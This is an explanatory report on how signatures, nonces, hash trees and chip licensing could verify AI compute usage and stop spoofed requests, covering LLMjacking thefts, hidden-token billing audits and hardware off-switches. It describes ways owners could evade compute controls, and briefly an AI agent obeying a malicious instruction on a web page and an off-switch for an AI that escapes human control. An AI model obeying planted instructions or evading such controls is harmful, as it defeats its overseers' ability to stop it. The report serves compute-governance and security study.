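# Cryptographic verification of compute usage: can signed messages and many-key schemes prevent spoofed requests for AI computation?

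## What is a request for AI computation, and how can it be spoofed?

Developers train and run large AI models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), housed by the thousand in data centers. A request for AI computation is a message that asks for time on these chips. Most requests travel within one company or between a company and its cloud provider, and a false one affects only those companies. False requests matter more widely when a law or treaty depends on how much computing somebody does. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent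 technical check.

Several researchers have proposed chips that compute only while they receive cryptographic permission. The controller, which grants or refuses permission, could then measure, limit or stop the computation. The controller might be a company's own security team, a chip maker, a regulator or a group of states. Such a scheme works only if its messages can be trusted. Spoofing a request here means making a chip, a controller or a monitor accept a false claim about who is asking for computation, who allowed it or how much of it took place.

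In these proposals, "many keys" can refer to two designs that solve different problems. In a one-time keys scheme, one chip stores hashes (short fingerprints) of many secret numbers and unlocks some computation for each secret number it receives. In a split-key scheme, several keyholders share one signing authority and must cooperate to produce a valid signature.

### From the user to the chip

Suppose a researcher wants 64 GPUs for one night. On many clusters, the request goes to Slurm, an open-source program that schedules jobs. According to NVIDIA, more than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers use Slurm, and so do developers of large AI models. NVIDIA bought Slurm's main developer, SchedMD, in December 2025.

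According to SchedMD, Slurm uses a central program to keep track of the servers and the queue, and to assign servers to a job when its turn comes. Each server runs a small program that waits for work, executes it and returns a status. The researcher's command to start the job goes straight to the assigned servers, so they need evidence that the central program approved it. The central program provides this by signing a credential, which states that this part of the job may run on these particular servers. Another program can record in a database what each job used.

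The researcher here is the requester, and the organisation that runs the data center is the operator. In an ordinary cluster, the operator is also the controller, because its scheduler allocates compute, and the monitor, because its database records how that compute is used. The chip plays no part in these decisions or records, and runs whatever the server's software sends it.

Proposals for governing AI hardware separate these roles. The controller or the monitor may be an outside body with little reason to trust the operator, and the chip performs the check instead of the server's software. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes licenses, which are signed messages that name a chip and the amount of work it may do. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits across each chip. Each circuit would block essential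 operations without current permission.

### Three messages to fake

The chip's side requests computation by telling the controller that the chip needs more. A forger can send this request in someone else's name. For example, the holder of a smuggled chip might pose as the holder of a registered one and collect the allowance. An owner might also request more than a chip needs and save the surplus for unapproved work.

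A license goes in the opposite direction from a request and authorizes a chip to compute. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways a chip's operator can cheat with one: counterfeit a license, use a genuine license twice, or load a license meant for one chip onto many. Only counterfeiting requires a forged signature, because the other two methods misuse a license whose signature is valid.

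The report gives the monitor the amount of computing done. A developer that spent 3 × 10²⁵ operations on a model could report 9 × 10²⁴ and stay below the EU's threshold. It could also send accurate figures for two of its clusters and omit a third, in which case every message would be true. O'Gara and colleagues treat such selective reporting as a reason to establish which devices took part in a training run, as well as to check what each device reports.

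Protecting one of these messages does little to protect the others. For example, Slurm's signed credential protects the grant, but it does not stop an administrator from editing the usage database later.

### The cryptographic tools

A *hash function* turns a text or file of any length into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the fingerprint of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. But anyone can compute a hash, so a fingerprint attached to a grant is not evidence of who wrote the grant.

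The least computationally demanding way to tie a message to its sender is to use a secret that sender and receiver share. Suppose the controller wants to send the grant "chip 17, 1,000 hours". It feeds the text *m* and the secret *k* into a function that yields a short *message authentication code*, *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), and sends *m* and *t* together. Chip 17 repeats the calculation with its own copy of *k* and compares the results. If someone changed 1,000 to 9,000 in transit, the codes won't match. But anyone who can check such a code can also make one, so an owner who extracts *k* from chip 17 can write grants for it at will.

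A *digital signature* removes that symmetry. The controller computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*), and the chip runs Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns yes or no. The public key cannot make signatures, so an attacker who reads it out of chip 17 still cannot forge one. But an attacker who replaces it with his own public key can sign messages that the chip will accept, which is why O'Gara and colleagues want the key in memory that nobody can modify. Signatures also help in disputes. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023) notes that the recipient can show a third party that the signer produced the message. With a shared secret, the recipient could have produced the code itself. The signature methods approved by NIST, the US standards institute, all use an approved hash function as well.

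Signatures alone don't stop a *replay*, in which an attacker resends an old signed message. If an attacker records Monday's signed grant of 1,000 hours and sends it again on Tuesday, the signature is still valid. The usual fix is a *nonce*, a number used only once. Chip 17 sends a random number, say 83201, with its request, and the controller signs "chip 17, 1,000 hours, in reply to 83201". On Tuesday the chip picks a new number, so it rejects Monday's grant, which contains the old one.

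Expiry times and lists of past messages can also block some reused messages. MUNGE, a program that authenticates users on Slurm clusters, makes its credentials expire after five minutes by default and rejects any that the same machine has already processed. But several machines can each accept the same credential within those five minutes. Loading one license onto many chips exploits the same kind of gap, and the remedy is to include the chip's identity in the signed text.

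Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *RFC 9334*, a reference document from the body that sets internet standards, that a signed nonce shows only that the signing happened after somebody chose the nonce. The values in the message may be much older. For example, a chip could sign a fresh nonce alongside last week's usage figure.

A *hash commitment* lets an inspector check later whether a record has been changed. Suppose an operator publishes the hash of its February usage log on 1 March, and the log shows 4,200 chip-hours. In June an inspector asks for the log and hashes it again. If the operator has since changed 4,200 to 2,400, the two hashes will differ. If an outsider could guess the log's contents, the operator adds a long random number before hashing, so that nobody can test guesses against the published hash. Matching hashes show that the log has not changed since 1 March, but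 not that it was accurate then.

A *meter* is a counter that records how much computation a chip has done. If it reads 40,210 hours before a job and 40,218 after, the job took eight hours. AI chips already count operations and data transfers, but engineers built those counters for finding faults and tuning performance, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can reset them. Signing the reading would identify the chip but wouldn't make the number more reliable.

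*Attestation* is a signed statement by hardware about its identity and the software it has loaded. Chip 17 might sign its serial number, the hash of its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) and a nonce from the verifier. The verifier compares the hash with that of the approved firmware. If they differ, chip 17 is running something else. Attestation alone doesn't show how much a chip has computed.

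### Who sent it, and whether to say yes

All these tools are for authentication, which means they help establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it. Authorization means deciding whether the sender should get what they requested, and it requires a policy. Engineers routinely keep the two separate. Slurm uses one component to authenticate messages and another for the credential that allows a job to run. A MUNGE credential gives the receiver the user's identity, and the decision about access comes afterwards. Birkholz and colleagues likewise separate the party that appraises a device's evidence from the party that acts on the result under its own rules.

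A dangerous request can be authentic. A customer with a valid account and signature may ask for 10,000 chips "for weather forecasting" and use them to train something else. The signature ties the customer to the stated purpose, which may help in court later, but it doesn't show that the customer told the truth.

A subtler method is to split a large job into smaller ones. Ansari cites a model by researchers at RAND, a US research institute, in which the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could be disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Each request could carry a genuine signature, and a controller that judged them one at a time against a limit just above 10²² would approve them all. Only someone who added them up, perhaps across several cloud companies, would detect the full training run. The controller would need a rule about total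 computation and some way to tell that the 58 accounts serve one customer, which better signatures would not provide.

### A ladder of attackers

How much the cryptography helps depends on what the attacker already has. The weakest attacker is an outsider with no key, who can read, alter, resend or block messages. Signatures and nonces work well against this attacker. The outsider can still block messages, which will stop a chip that needs permission to keep running, but blocking doesn't let anyone obtain computation by fraud.

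A stolen key is much worse, because every message forged with it passes every check. In February 2026, MUNGE's maintainer disclosed a flaw in the software (Dunlap, 2026, *CVE-2026-25506*). According to NIST's *CVE-2026-25506 Detail*, a person with an ordinary account on a machine could extract secret key material from MUNGE's memory and then pose as any user, including the administrator. Dunlap knew of no attacks using the flaw, and a corrected version was ready.

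A stolen key still works after the program is patched, until the site replaces the key. Dunlap told sites to schedule downtime and generate new keys. But in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*, Wickberg (2026), NVIDIA's director for Slurm, advised against this for sites that had patched promptly, because the key cannot be changed safely while a cluster is running. Replacing keys inside chips around the world is unlikely to be easier than replacing one in a single data center.

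An insider with administrator rights can obtain unauthorised compute without stealing anything. Slurm's tools let administrators change the configuration and manage the database of users and accounts. An insider can therefore raise a limit, let the scheduler sign the grant as usual, and then alter the records to hide the change. The signature is genuine because the system issued it. Defences against this attacker rely on something one person can't control alone, such as a second person's approval or a log whose hash an outsider already holds.

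The next attacker is an owner with physical access to the chip. Ansari lists disturbing the supply voltage at the right instant so that a check gives the wrong result, inferring a key from tiny variations in power use, and probing the circuit directly. O'Gara and colleagues describe an owner who reads the private key out of a chip and loads it onto another device, which can then respond as the first chip from a different place.

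The most capable attacker is a state, which may own chips itself and may have laboratories that can rewire a finished circuit with a focused ion beam. Ansari thinks rewiring thousands of chips this way is implausible and worries more about a back door that a state inserts during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

These rungs describe an attacker's access, but not how much the attacker minds being caught. O'Gara and colleagues, following earlier work by Aarne and others, sort adversaries by how averse they are to discovery, from very averse to indifferent. A cloud company with 100,000 chips has full physical access to them, but it may not dare to drill into them if inspectors visit. A seal that shows damage could be enough for such an owner, but it will not deter a government that has already decided to leave an agreement.

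### Why the owner is the hard case

Ordinary computer security protects the owner, who chooses the protections, keeps the keys and checks the logs for problems. O'Gara and colleagues observe that much work on chip security has aimed to protect users' privacy and confidentiality, whereas a chip that enforces limits has to withstand possible attacks by its own user. For example, NVIDIA designed the security features of its H100, a widely used AI chip, for clouds where many customers share machines. RAND researchers quoted by Ansari found that these features do not protect the GPU itself against physical attack.

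Some existing devices are designed to resist tampering by the person who holds them. Birkholz and colleagues mention mobile phones and the small authenticators that people use to log in to websites, whose users must not be able to extract the keys used to authenticate the device. It is uncertain how far this experience applies to AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues write that much of the research on tamper resistance concerns smart cards and other low-power parts. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and any protective shell around it has to let the heat out. The incentive to tamper is also stronger, because secret computing could bring an economic or military advantage.

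Security normally depends on operators wanting to fix flaws. When Dunlap announced the flaw in MUNGE, operators had good reason to install the fix, because forged credentials would have hurt them. An owner who wants to avoid metering has the opposite incentive, and might deliberately keep a chip whose firmware has a known flaw. The controller would then have to check remotely which firmware version the chip is running. Attestation is meant for this, but the key that signs the attestation is inside the chip, in the owner's building.

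## Do signed requests protect cloud AI services today?

A cloud provider keeps its AI chips in its own buildings, so a customer cannot open one and extract a key. Customers reach the chips only by sending messages over the internet, and the provider bills whichever account a message appears to come from. This gives criminals a reason to fake requests, since someone else pays for the computation they get.

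Mandiant, a security business owned by Google, handled several such thefts in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and some bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) the thieves use.

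### API keys and signed requests

AI companies usually identify a customer's software by an API key, a long random string that the software sends with every request. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another.) The key is a *bearer* key, meaning it works for anyone who has a copy. Encrypting the connection hides the key from eavesdroppers, but if the encryption ends at a gateway, a program through which a company routes its requests, the gateway can read the key.

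When software signs its requests, it keeps the key and sends only a signature calculated with it. Someone who intercepts the message gets a signature that fits that one request. Backman, Richer and Sporny, in *RFC 9421*, define a standard way to do this for web traffic. Suppose a company asks a model to summarise a contract in at most 500 tokens, the word fragments by which AI services measure and price text. The signed request might contain these fields:

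| Field | Example | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Method and address | POST, to the summary service at ai.example.com | Redirecting the request to another service |
| Body hash | Fingerprint of the contract and the 500-token limit | Swapping the contract, or raising 500 to 50,000 |
| Timestamp | Created 14:02:10, expires 14:07:10 | Saving the request and sending it again next week |
| Nonce | 59174 | Sending a second copy before 14:07:10 |
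| Key identifier | contracts-team-3 | None; it shows the service which key to check against |
| Signature | Calculated over all the fields above | Writing a request without the key, or editing any signed field |

Each of these defences depends on a check by the service. For example, the signature protects the contract only through its hash. Backman and colleagues warn that the service must also hash the body it received and compare the result with the signed hash. Otherwise an attacker can replace the contract and leave the old hash in place, and the signature will still verify. The service also has to remember which nonces it has already accepted. The standard makes nonces optional, and its own sample of a signed request has a timestamp but no nonce.

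A service can also stop checking signatures without anyone noticing. Developers sometimes turn the check off while debugging. If they leave it off, ordinary traffic won't reveal the mistake, because correctly signed requests succeed either way. Backman and colleagues therefore recommend testing with invalid signatures too.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has its own signing scheme, Signature Version 4. The customer's software puts the request into a standard form, calculates a signature from it with the customer's secret, and attaches the signature to the request. AWS repeats the calculation and checks that the two signatures match. According to AWS's *Amazon Signature Version 4 for API requests*, a request must in most cases arrive within five minutes of its timestamp, the same period that MUNGE allows by default.

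AWS shares the signing secret with the customer, so it can check a request by recomputing the signature. This makes the signature a message authentication code, which would not settle a dispute over who sent an expensive request because either party could have produced it. RFC 9421 allows both message authentication codes and true digital signatures.

### Which thefts would signing have stopped?

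Signing would have helped most against a trick used by a group that Google tracks as UNC6993. The group ran a fake portal for people who wanted to join a community of LLM users. Visitors pasted in data containing an active access token, a temporary credential that a service issues after login. The token let the attackers skip the password and the second login step. If the service had also required a signature from a key stored on the visitor's own machine, the token would have been useless by itself.

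It is less clear that signing would have stopped another group, which collected API keys from public code on GitHub. The group tested the keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. A programmer who accidentally publishes an API key could do the same with a signing key. It is safer to keep the signing key in a separate security chip that makes signatures but never releases the key. A bearer key can't be protected this way because the software has to send it with every request.

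According to Help Net Security, the thieves most often got in with a stolen cloud credential. Signing makes little difference in those cases. In *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, Shivam recounts a case from May 2026 described by the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker got into a cloud identity with a long-term access key. The cloud service at first refused access to its AI models, so the attacker obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions and completed the remaining requirements in the administrator's console. The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, more than 1,600 a second, before the service began to limit them.

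If this had happened on AWS, all of those requests could have carried correct signatures, because the attacker had the credentials that AWS customers use to sign requests. Each request would have had a matching hash and a recent timestamp.

Signing would also not have stopped an attacker who used a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway for AI requests, to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. The gateway correctly identified whose key it was but gave the key too many permissions, which is a failure of authorization. In several other incidents, the victim's AI services were off until intruders used stolen keys to switch them on. A company may not monitor its spending on a service it doesn't use.

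### The market for resold access

Some thieves sell stolen access to AI models instead of using it themselves. Google's researchers found one group of criminals breaking into companies and another running "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. One of these, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250, and the researchers think Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

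Illegally resold API access also aids other crimes. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The agency thought the attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

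Resellers make it hard to know who is using a model. In the CrowdStrike case, many of the requests seemed to come from a reseller's customers, routed through one compromised account. A reseller with a signing key could sign every customer's request before passing it on. The provider would then see valid signatures from one account, which would identify the key but not the hundreds of people whose requests were signed with it.

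Victims can cancel a stolen key once they discover the theft. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims cancelled keys. But cancellation works only if the account holder wants the misuse to stop. A customer who willingly rents out an account has no reason to report it, and a chip owner who sells unused licenses would have none either.

### Valid signatures on unwanted requests

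A criminal who can't steal an account can open one under a false name. The service then registers the criminal's own key, and every later signature is valid. Those signatures show only that the same key-holder has come back, so the service has to catch the fraud at registration or from later behaviour. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC recommends slowing down registrations from disposable email addresses, limiting how many requests each account and API token can make, and monitoring for unusual behaviour.

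Software can also sign a request that its owner would have refused. Google's researchers mention people who persuaded customer-support chatbots to write computer code for them. The company running such a chatbot pays for the model behind it, and its server sends the request for code to the model under the company's own account. If the server signed its requests, it would sign this one too, even though nobody had stolen the key. The same could happen to a software agent that reads a malicious instruction on a web page and acts on it. Human signers can also be deceived, including those who share a split key.

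Limits on use do more in these cases than stronger authentication would. A cap of $5,000 a day would have prevented a bill of $100,000, though it would not have kept the thieves out of any account. But an attacker with enough accounts can stay below the cap on each, as with a training run split into small jobs.

### When the provider inflates the bill

Customers could deceive a provider about a request, but a provider could also deceive its customers about how much computation a request used. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer. Providers usually hide these workings, partly so that competitors cannot train models on them, but still charge for every hidden token.

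Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *CoIn* that hidden tokens often outnumber visible ones by more than ten to one. They cite a run of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), more than 60% of that money paid for hidden reasoning, so misreporting the hidden tokens by 30% could have cost the customer over $12,000.

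RFC 9421 lets a server sign its response together with parts of the request. With a bill signed this way, a customer could later show that the provider charged for 9,000 hidden tokens on a particular question, but not whether the model produced that many.

Sun and colleagues propose a method called CoIn, which uses a *hash tree* to commit the provider to a long list with a single hash. If the hidden reasoning has eight tokens, the provider makes a fingerprint of each token and hashes each fingerprint. It then joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes. Repeating this step gives two hashes, then one. The provider sends this last hash, called the *root*, to an independent auditor.

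If the customer picks token 6, the provider reveals that token's fingerprint and three hashes: one for token 5, one for tokens 7 and 8 together, and one for tokens 1 to 4. The auditor combines them and should get the same root. If the provider has changed token 6 since sending the root, the result will differ. Even for a list of a million tokens, each check needs only 20 such hashes.

A provider that commits to 3,000 tokens but bills for 9,000 cannot produce token 7,412 if the customer asks to check it. However, the provider could add 6,000 junk tokens before building the tree, and all of them would pass the check.

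CoIn therefore also checks whether the tokens make sense. Each fingerprint consists of *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a token and of the block of text around it. The auditor chooses the program that calculates them, and the provider runs it. One small neural network scores how well sampled tokens fit their block, and another scores how well the block fits the final answer. The audit starts with 30% of the blocks and checks more if the scores are poor. If the provider still hasn't passed after every block is checked, CoIn flags the provider, and the customer can ask to see the original text.

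Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, to which they had added fake tokens. Their headline detection rate of 94.7% applies when there are three fake tokens for every real one, which would quadruple the charge for hidden reasoning. When 10% of the tokens were fake, CoIn detected 40.1% of cases. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider gains little from such small inflation. That is true for one answer, but a large provider could inflate millions of answers this way.

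Repeated audits would help. If each audit independently has a 40.1% chance of catching the padding, five audits have a 92% chance of catching it at least once. But honest providers would also fail some audits. The network that compares blocks with answers wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine blocks, and the network that compares tokens with their block wrongly rejected about 17%. To limit false accusations, CoIn checks more blocks before it flags a provider. Some errors are probably unavoidable, since real reasoning includes dead ends that have little to do with the answer. A customer would need to know how often honest answers fail before treating a few failures as fraud.

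Sun and colleagues also did not test what may be the best way to cheat, which is to have a cheap language model write plausible extra reasoning about the same question. This would presumably be harder to detect than the padding they did test: random tokens, tokens similar to or copied from the exchange, reasoning about other questions, and related text from elsewhere. A provider could also have its real model produce more reasoning than the question needs. CoIn would count those tokens correctly, but the customer would still pay more than necessary.

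CoIn needs the provider's cooperation because only the provider can build the hash tree. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens* describes PALACE, a method that customers can use on their own. It estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the visible answer. This is better for detecting gross overcharging than a 10% increase, because a model may reason at very different lengths about similar questions. Checking the count more closely would require evidence from the machines that ran the model, which proposals for outside audits of data centers try to obtain.

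## How would a chip that runs only on signed permission work?

A cloud provider can stop a customer by ignoring their requests, but a chip maker can't stop a buyer from running a chip in the buyer's own building. Licensing schemes would give the maker or a regulator that power by requiring chips that run only with signed permission.

An early version of the idea was called crypto-fed computation. An AI chip would need a steady supply of cryptographic keys or messages, and would slow down or stop without them. The controller could measure a site's computation by counting the permissions it sent there, and could limit a large project by sending no more. The scheme would also act as an off-switch, because an AI system that people had lost control of would soon run out of permissions unless it had also captured the source of the keys.

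The proposer wanted a lock that nobody could defeat without more or less remanufacturing the chip. The chip also had to request more permission in a way that nobody could spoof, since otherwise a third party could pose as the chip and collect its keys.

One of the proposed schemes uses a continuous exchange of signed messages, while the others use tradable tokens and one-time keys. The chip's computing core and a separate controlling device each have a private key that never leaves them, and they swap public keys when they are first set up. When core 17 is running out of permitted operations, it signs a message such as "core 17 requests a trillion more operations". The controlling device checks the signature, approves or refuses the request, and signs its reply. The core checks that signature and, if the request was approved, continues running. One controlling device could serve many cores.

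A working version would also need a nonce or a counter in each reply to prevent replays, and a meter in the core that the owner can't reset. The proposer worried about the software the core uses to send and receive messages, because it would have to resist tampering by whoever holds the chip.

James Petrie, who co-wrote O'Gara's report, has worked out two designs in more detail. In both, the chip checks the controller's signature but doesn't have to sign its own requests.

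### Offline licensing

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the US think tank CNAS, compares a chip's operating license to the product key that unlocks paid software. A security module on the chip would stop it from running without a current license issued for that chip. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie looks for the simplest version of this that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, without changing the hardware.

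The licensing is "offline" because the chip can check a license without a network connection. Some data centers keep their machines off the internet for security, and their staff could carry licenses in on a storage device.

Each license is a small signed file that contains the chip's identity number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. The chip handles the license as follows:

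1. At start-up, the chip confirms that its manufacturer signed its firmware, then looks in its memory for a license.
2. It checks the license's signature with the controller's public key. It also checks that the license names this chip, that the allowance is sensible (not negative, for example) and that the license number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It permanently records the license number, then adds the allowance to its meter.
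4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute until it gets it.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim was only to switch chips on or off, not to distinguish between kinds of work. Cycles measure how long a chip ran, so the controller can calculate the most work the chip could have done. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second could perform at most 5 × 10²⁰ operations on the example license. Training a model past the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take at least 20,000 such licenses.

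The defence against reusing a license depends on the record made in step 3. An owner who can rewrite the memory that holds this record can restore a copy from before license 12 was used, and the chip will accept that license again. Signing the record wouldn't help, because the old copy has a valid signature too. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in fuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore.

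A chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If each license burns one fuse and the chip must work for five years, each license must last at least 18 days on average with 100 fuses, or about two months with 30. An owner who had just loaded a license could keep computing for that long after the controller decided to stop the chip. Every restart would also burn another fuse, because the chip in this design loses its unspent allowance when it powers off.

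Petrie offers a fallback for chips without secure memory. The chip generates a random number each time it starts, and the owner gets the controller to sign a permission for that number. The chip then doesn't need to store old licenses, but the controller has to sign a new permission every time a chip restarts.

The firmware is a weak point. It contains the controller's public key, and the manufacturer's signature protects it from changes. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's private key could sign firmware that contains a different controller's public key or has no license check. Old firmware from before the licensing scheme also has a genuine signature. The chip rejects firmware below a stored minimum version number, which can only go up, but the number rises only when somebody installs an update that raises it.

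In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose making licensing part of a worldwide "pause button" for training AI. They rate licensing's resistance to tampering as low when it relies on firmware, but expect it could be ready within a year. They cite the precedent of Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses that switch on extra features in Intel's processors. This is evidence that a commercial chip can work with licenses, but weaker evidence that the licenses would be secure, since a customer who cheats Intel gains only the price of the fee.

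### Thousands of locks on one chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small locks, called security blocks, through the chip's circuits. Each one works independently, so an attacker has no single lock to target.

When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random 128-bit nonce, and the chip's ordinary circuits collect the nonces and pass them, usually through the owner, to the controller. The controller signs a license for each nonce it approves. The block checks the signature with a public key that is built into its wiring and cannot be changed after manufacture. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance. Each operation the block handles lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops doing its share of the chip's work.

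That share can be very simple, such as sending a packet of data left or right depending on its address, as long as the chip gives wrong results without it.

The blocks take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for each block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

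Random nonces prevent the reuse of old licenses, as fuses do in the firmware design. Each license works only for the nonce it was issued for, so a block doesn't need to remember which licenses it has used, provided that it never picks the same nonce twice. There are 2¹²⁸ possible nonces, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Petrie assumes that the controller has already issued 36 trillion licenses and divides that by the number of possible nonces, which gives a chance of about 10⁻²⁵ that a new nonce matches an old one.

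Petrie calculates the figure of 36 trillion from a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years, but those numbers multiply to 3.65 trillion. The stated total would require 10,000 blocks per chip. With 1,000 blocks, the chance of a match would be ten times smaller. Even with 36 trillion old licenses, an attacker who made every block on a million chips try a new nonce each second would wait about 30 million years for a match.

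An attacker would more likely make the numbers less random. Suppose some interference left only 30 unpredictable bits in each nonce. A block would then choose from about a billion numbers, and an attacker who had saved licenses for a million of them would find a match about once in every thousand tries. Petrie suggests mixing several sources of randomness, so that spoiling one isn't enough. Some blocks could instead build each nonce from their own identity number and a counter, without any randomness. For daily licenses over five years, the counter would need about 2,000 bits of write-once memory. Writing to that memory takes a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might be able to cut off.

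### The work of signing

Each block needs its own license, so a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 10 billion signatures for every renewal. If they renewed once a day, the controller would have to make about 116,000 signatures a second.

Ordinary servers could manage that, but Petrie wants the private key kept in hardware security modules, which sign messages without releasing the key and are often slower. Demand would also come in bursts. A power cut at a site with 100,000 chips would reset all their allowances to zero, and the site would need a billion signatures to resume full work. A controller that could make only 116,000 signatures a second would take almost two and a half hours to supply them, even if it served no other site.

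The hash trees that CoIn uses to audit hidden tokens could reduce this load, though Petrie doesn't propose using them. The controller could put all 10,000 nonces from one chip into a tree and sign only the root. It would then make a million signatures per renewal, or about 12 a second, instead of 10 billion. Each block would receive the signed root and the 14 or so hashes that connect its nonce to the root, and would need enough circuitry to check them.

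Petrie estimates that a chip's request would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, and notes that this may worry operators who keep their data centers off the internet to prevent leaks. That estimate suits a chip with 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, the nonces would take up 160 kilobytes, and a site with 100,000 chips would send out 16 gigabytes at each renewal. Because nonces and encrypted data both look random, an inspector checking the outgoing data could not tell whether someone had replaced part of it with encrypted stolen files.

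### Which chip is asking?

The main version of the off-switch stores only a public key on the chip, so there is no secret to extract. Without a secret, however, a block cannot prove its identity. Its nonce is only a random number, which anyone can produce, so the controller can find out whose account submitted a nonce but not which chip generated it.

Petrie leaves the decision about whom to authorize outside the design and doesn't discuss this gap, but an owner could exploit it. Suppose a company registers 10,000 chips and secretly sells 500 of them to a buyer in a country under export controls. The buyer sends nonces from those chips to the company, which submits them with the nonces from its remaining 9,500. The controller receives the number of requests it expects from an account it recognises, so it signs them all. The company then forwards the licenses for the 500 chips to the buyer.

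The controller still knows that it has licensed no more than 10,000 chips' worth of computation. That may be enough for a rule about total computation, but it is nearly useless for an export control, which depends on who has the chips and where they are.

Offline licensing handles stolen chips somewhat better because each license names one chip. If an owner reports a chip stolen, the controller can stop issuing licenses for its identity number. With randomly generated nonces, the controller could not single out the stolen chip, although the thief would still need help from someone with an approved account.

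But naming the chip doesn't prove that the request came from it. Owners must be able to read a chip's identity number to apply for a license, and Petrie suggests that they could send the numbers by email. The company in the example could keep applying for licenses for the 500 chips it no longer has. Petrie accepts that smugglers could obtain licenses through false applications and proposes surprise inspections to find missing chips. CNAS likewise concludes that on-chip mechanisms would need a system for tracking who owns each chip and some inspections.

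In crypto-fed computation, a chip signs its license requests, so someone who knows only its identity number can't forge one. But the chip must then contain a private key, and its owner has the best opportunity to extract it. O'Gara and colleagues describe copying the key to a second device as a way to fake a chip's location, and the same method would work for faking license requests.

The harm from a stolen key depends on what the chip uses the key for. Suppose a chip signs requests with a private key but checks licenses with the controller's public key. An attacker who extracts the private key can lie about which chip sent a request but can't forge a license, so adding a request key need not weaken the license check. The controller is then roughly as well off as it would have been without signed requests, unless it had stopped inspecting chips because it trusted the signatures.

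The risk is greater if the chip uses a secret to check licenses. Petrie proposes including some blocks that do this, in case public-key cryptography fails. Each would share a secret key with the controller, and anyone who extracted the key could write licenses for that block. Petrie would therefore give every block a different secret, so that unlocking a whole chip would require extracting thousands of them. The controller could also recognise a block by its secret, or by nonces built from an identity number and a counter.

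An owner might not need to steal a request key. In the off-switch design, the circuits that collect the nonces lie outside the security blocks, and Petrie treats everything outside the blocks as untrusted. If one key signed for all of chip 17, the owner could feed chip 17 nonces from a smuggled chip and get a genuine signature on them. Giving each block its own signing key could prevent this, but it would put thousands of private keys on every chip. Alternatively, the license could name the chip as well as the nonce, and each block could permanently store its chip's identity. The smuggled chip's blocks would then reject a license for chip 17.

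### Saving licenses for later

An owner who expects the controller to cut off permission may try to stockpile it. The crypto-fed computation proposal acknowledges that a chip could request more credit than it needs and save the excess, but describes this problem as quite easy to reduce.

With offline licensing, the reserve would be a folder of unused licenses. Petrie suggests that before issuing more, a regulator could require the chip to attest that it has used its earlier ones. The controller could also issue only a few at a time. Attestation would mean the chip again needs a private key, since it can't sign a statement about its licenses without one.

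In the off-switch design, saving licenses as files would be harder, because each license works only for the nonce that a block has just generated. But an owner could build up a reserve by loading licenses into the chip, since each one adds to a block's allowance and only operations reduce it. If a daily license allows a day of full-speed work and the owner runs the chip at half speed, after 100 days the chip would have 50 days of full-speed work in reserve. A power cut would erase the reserve, but the owner could install backup power. Petrie doesn't describe an upper limit on the allowance. A limit of, say, two days' work would keep the reserve small.

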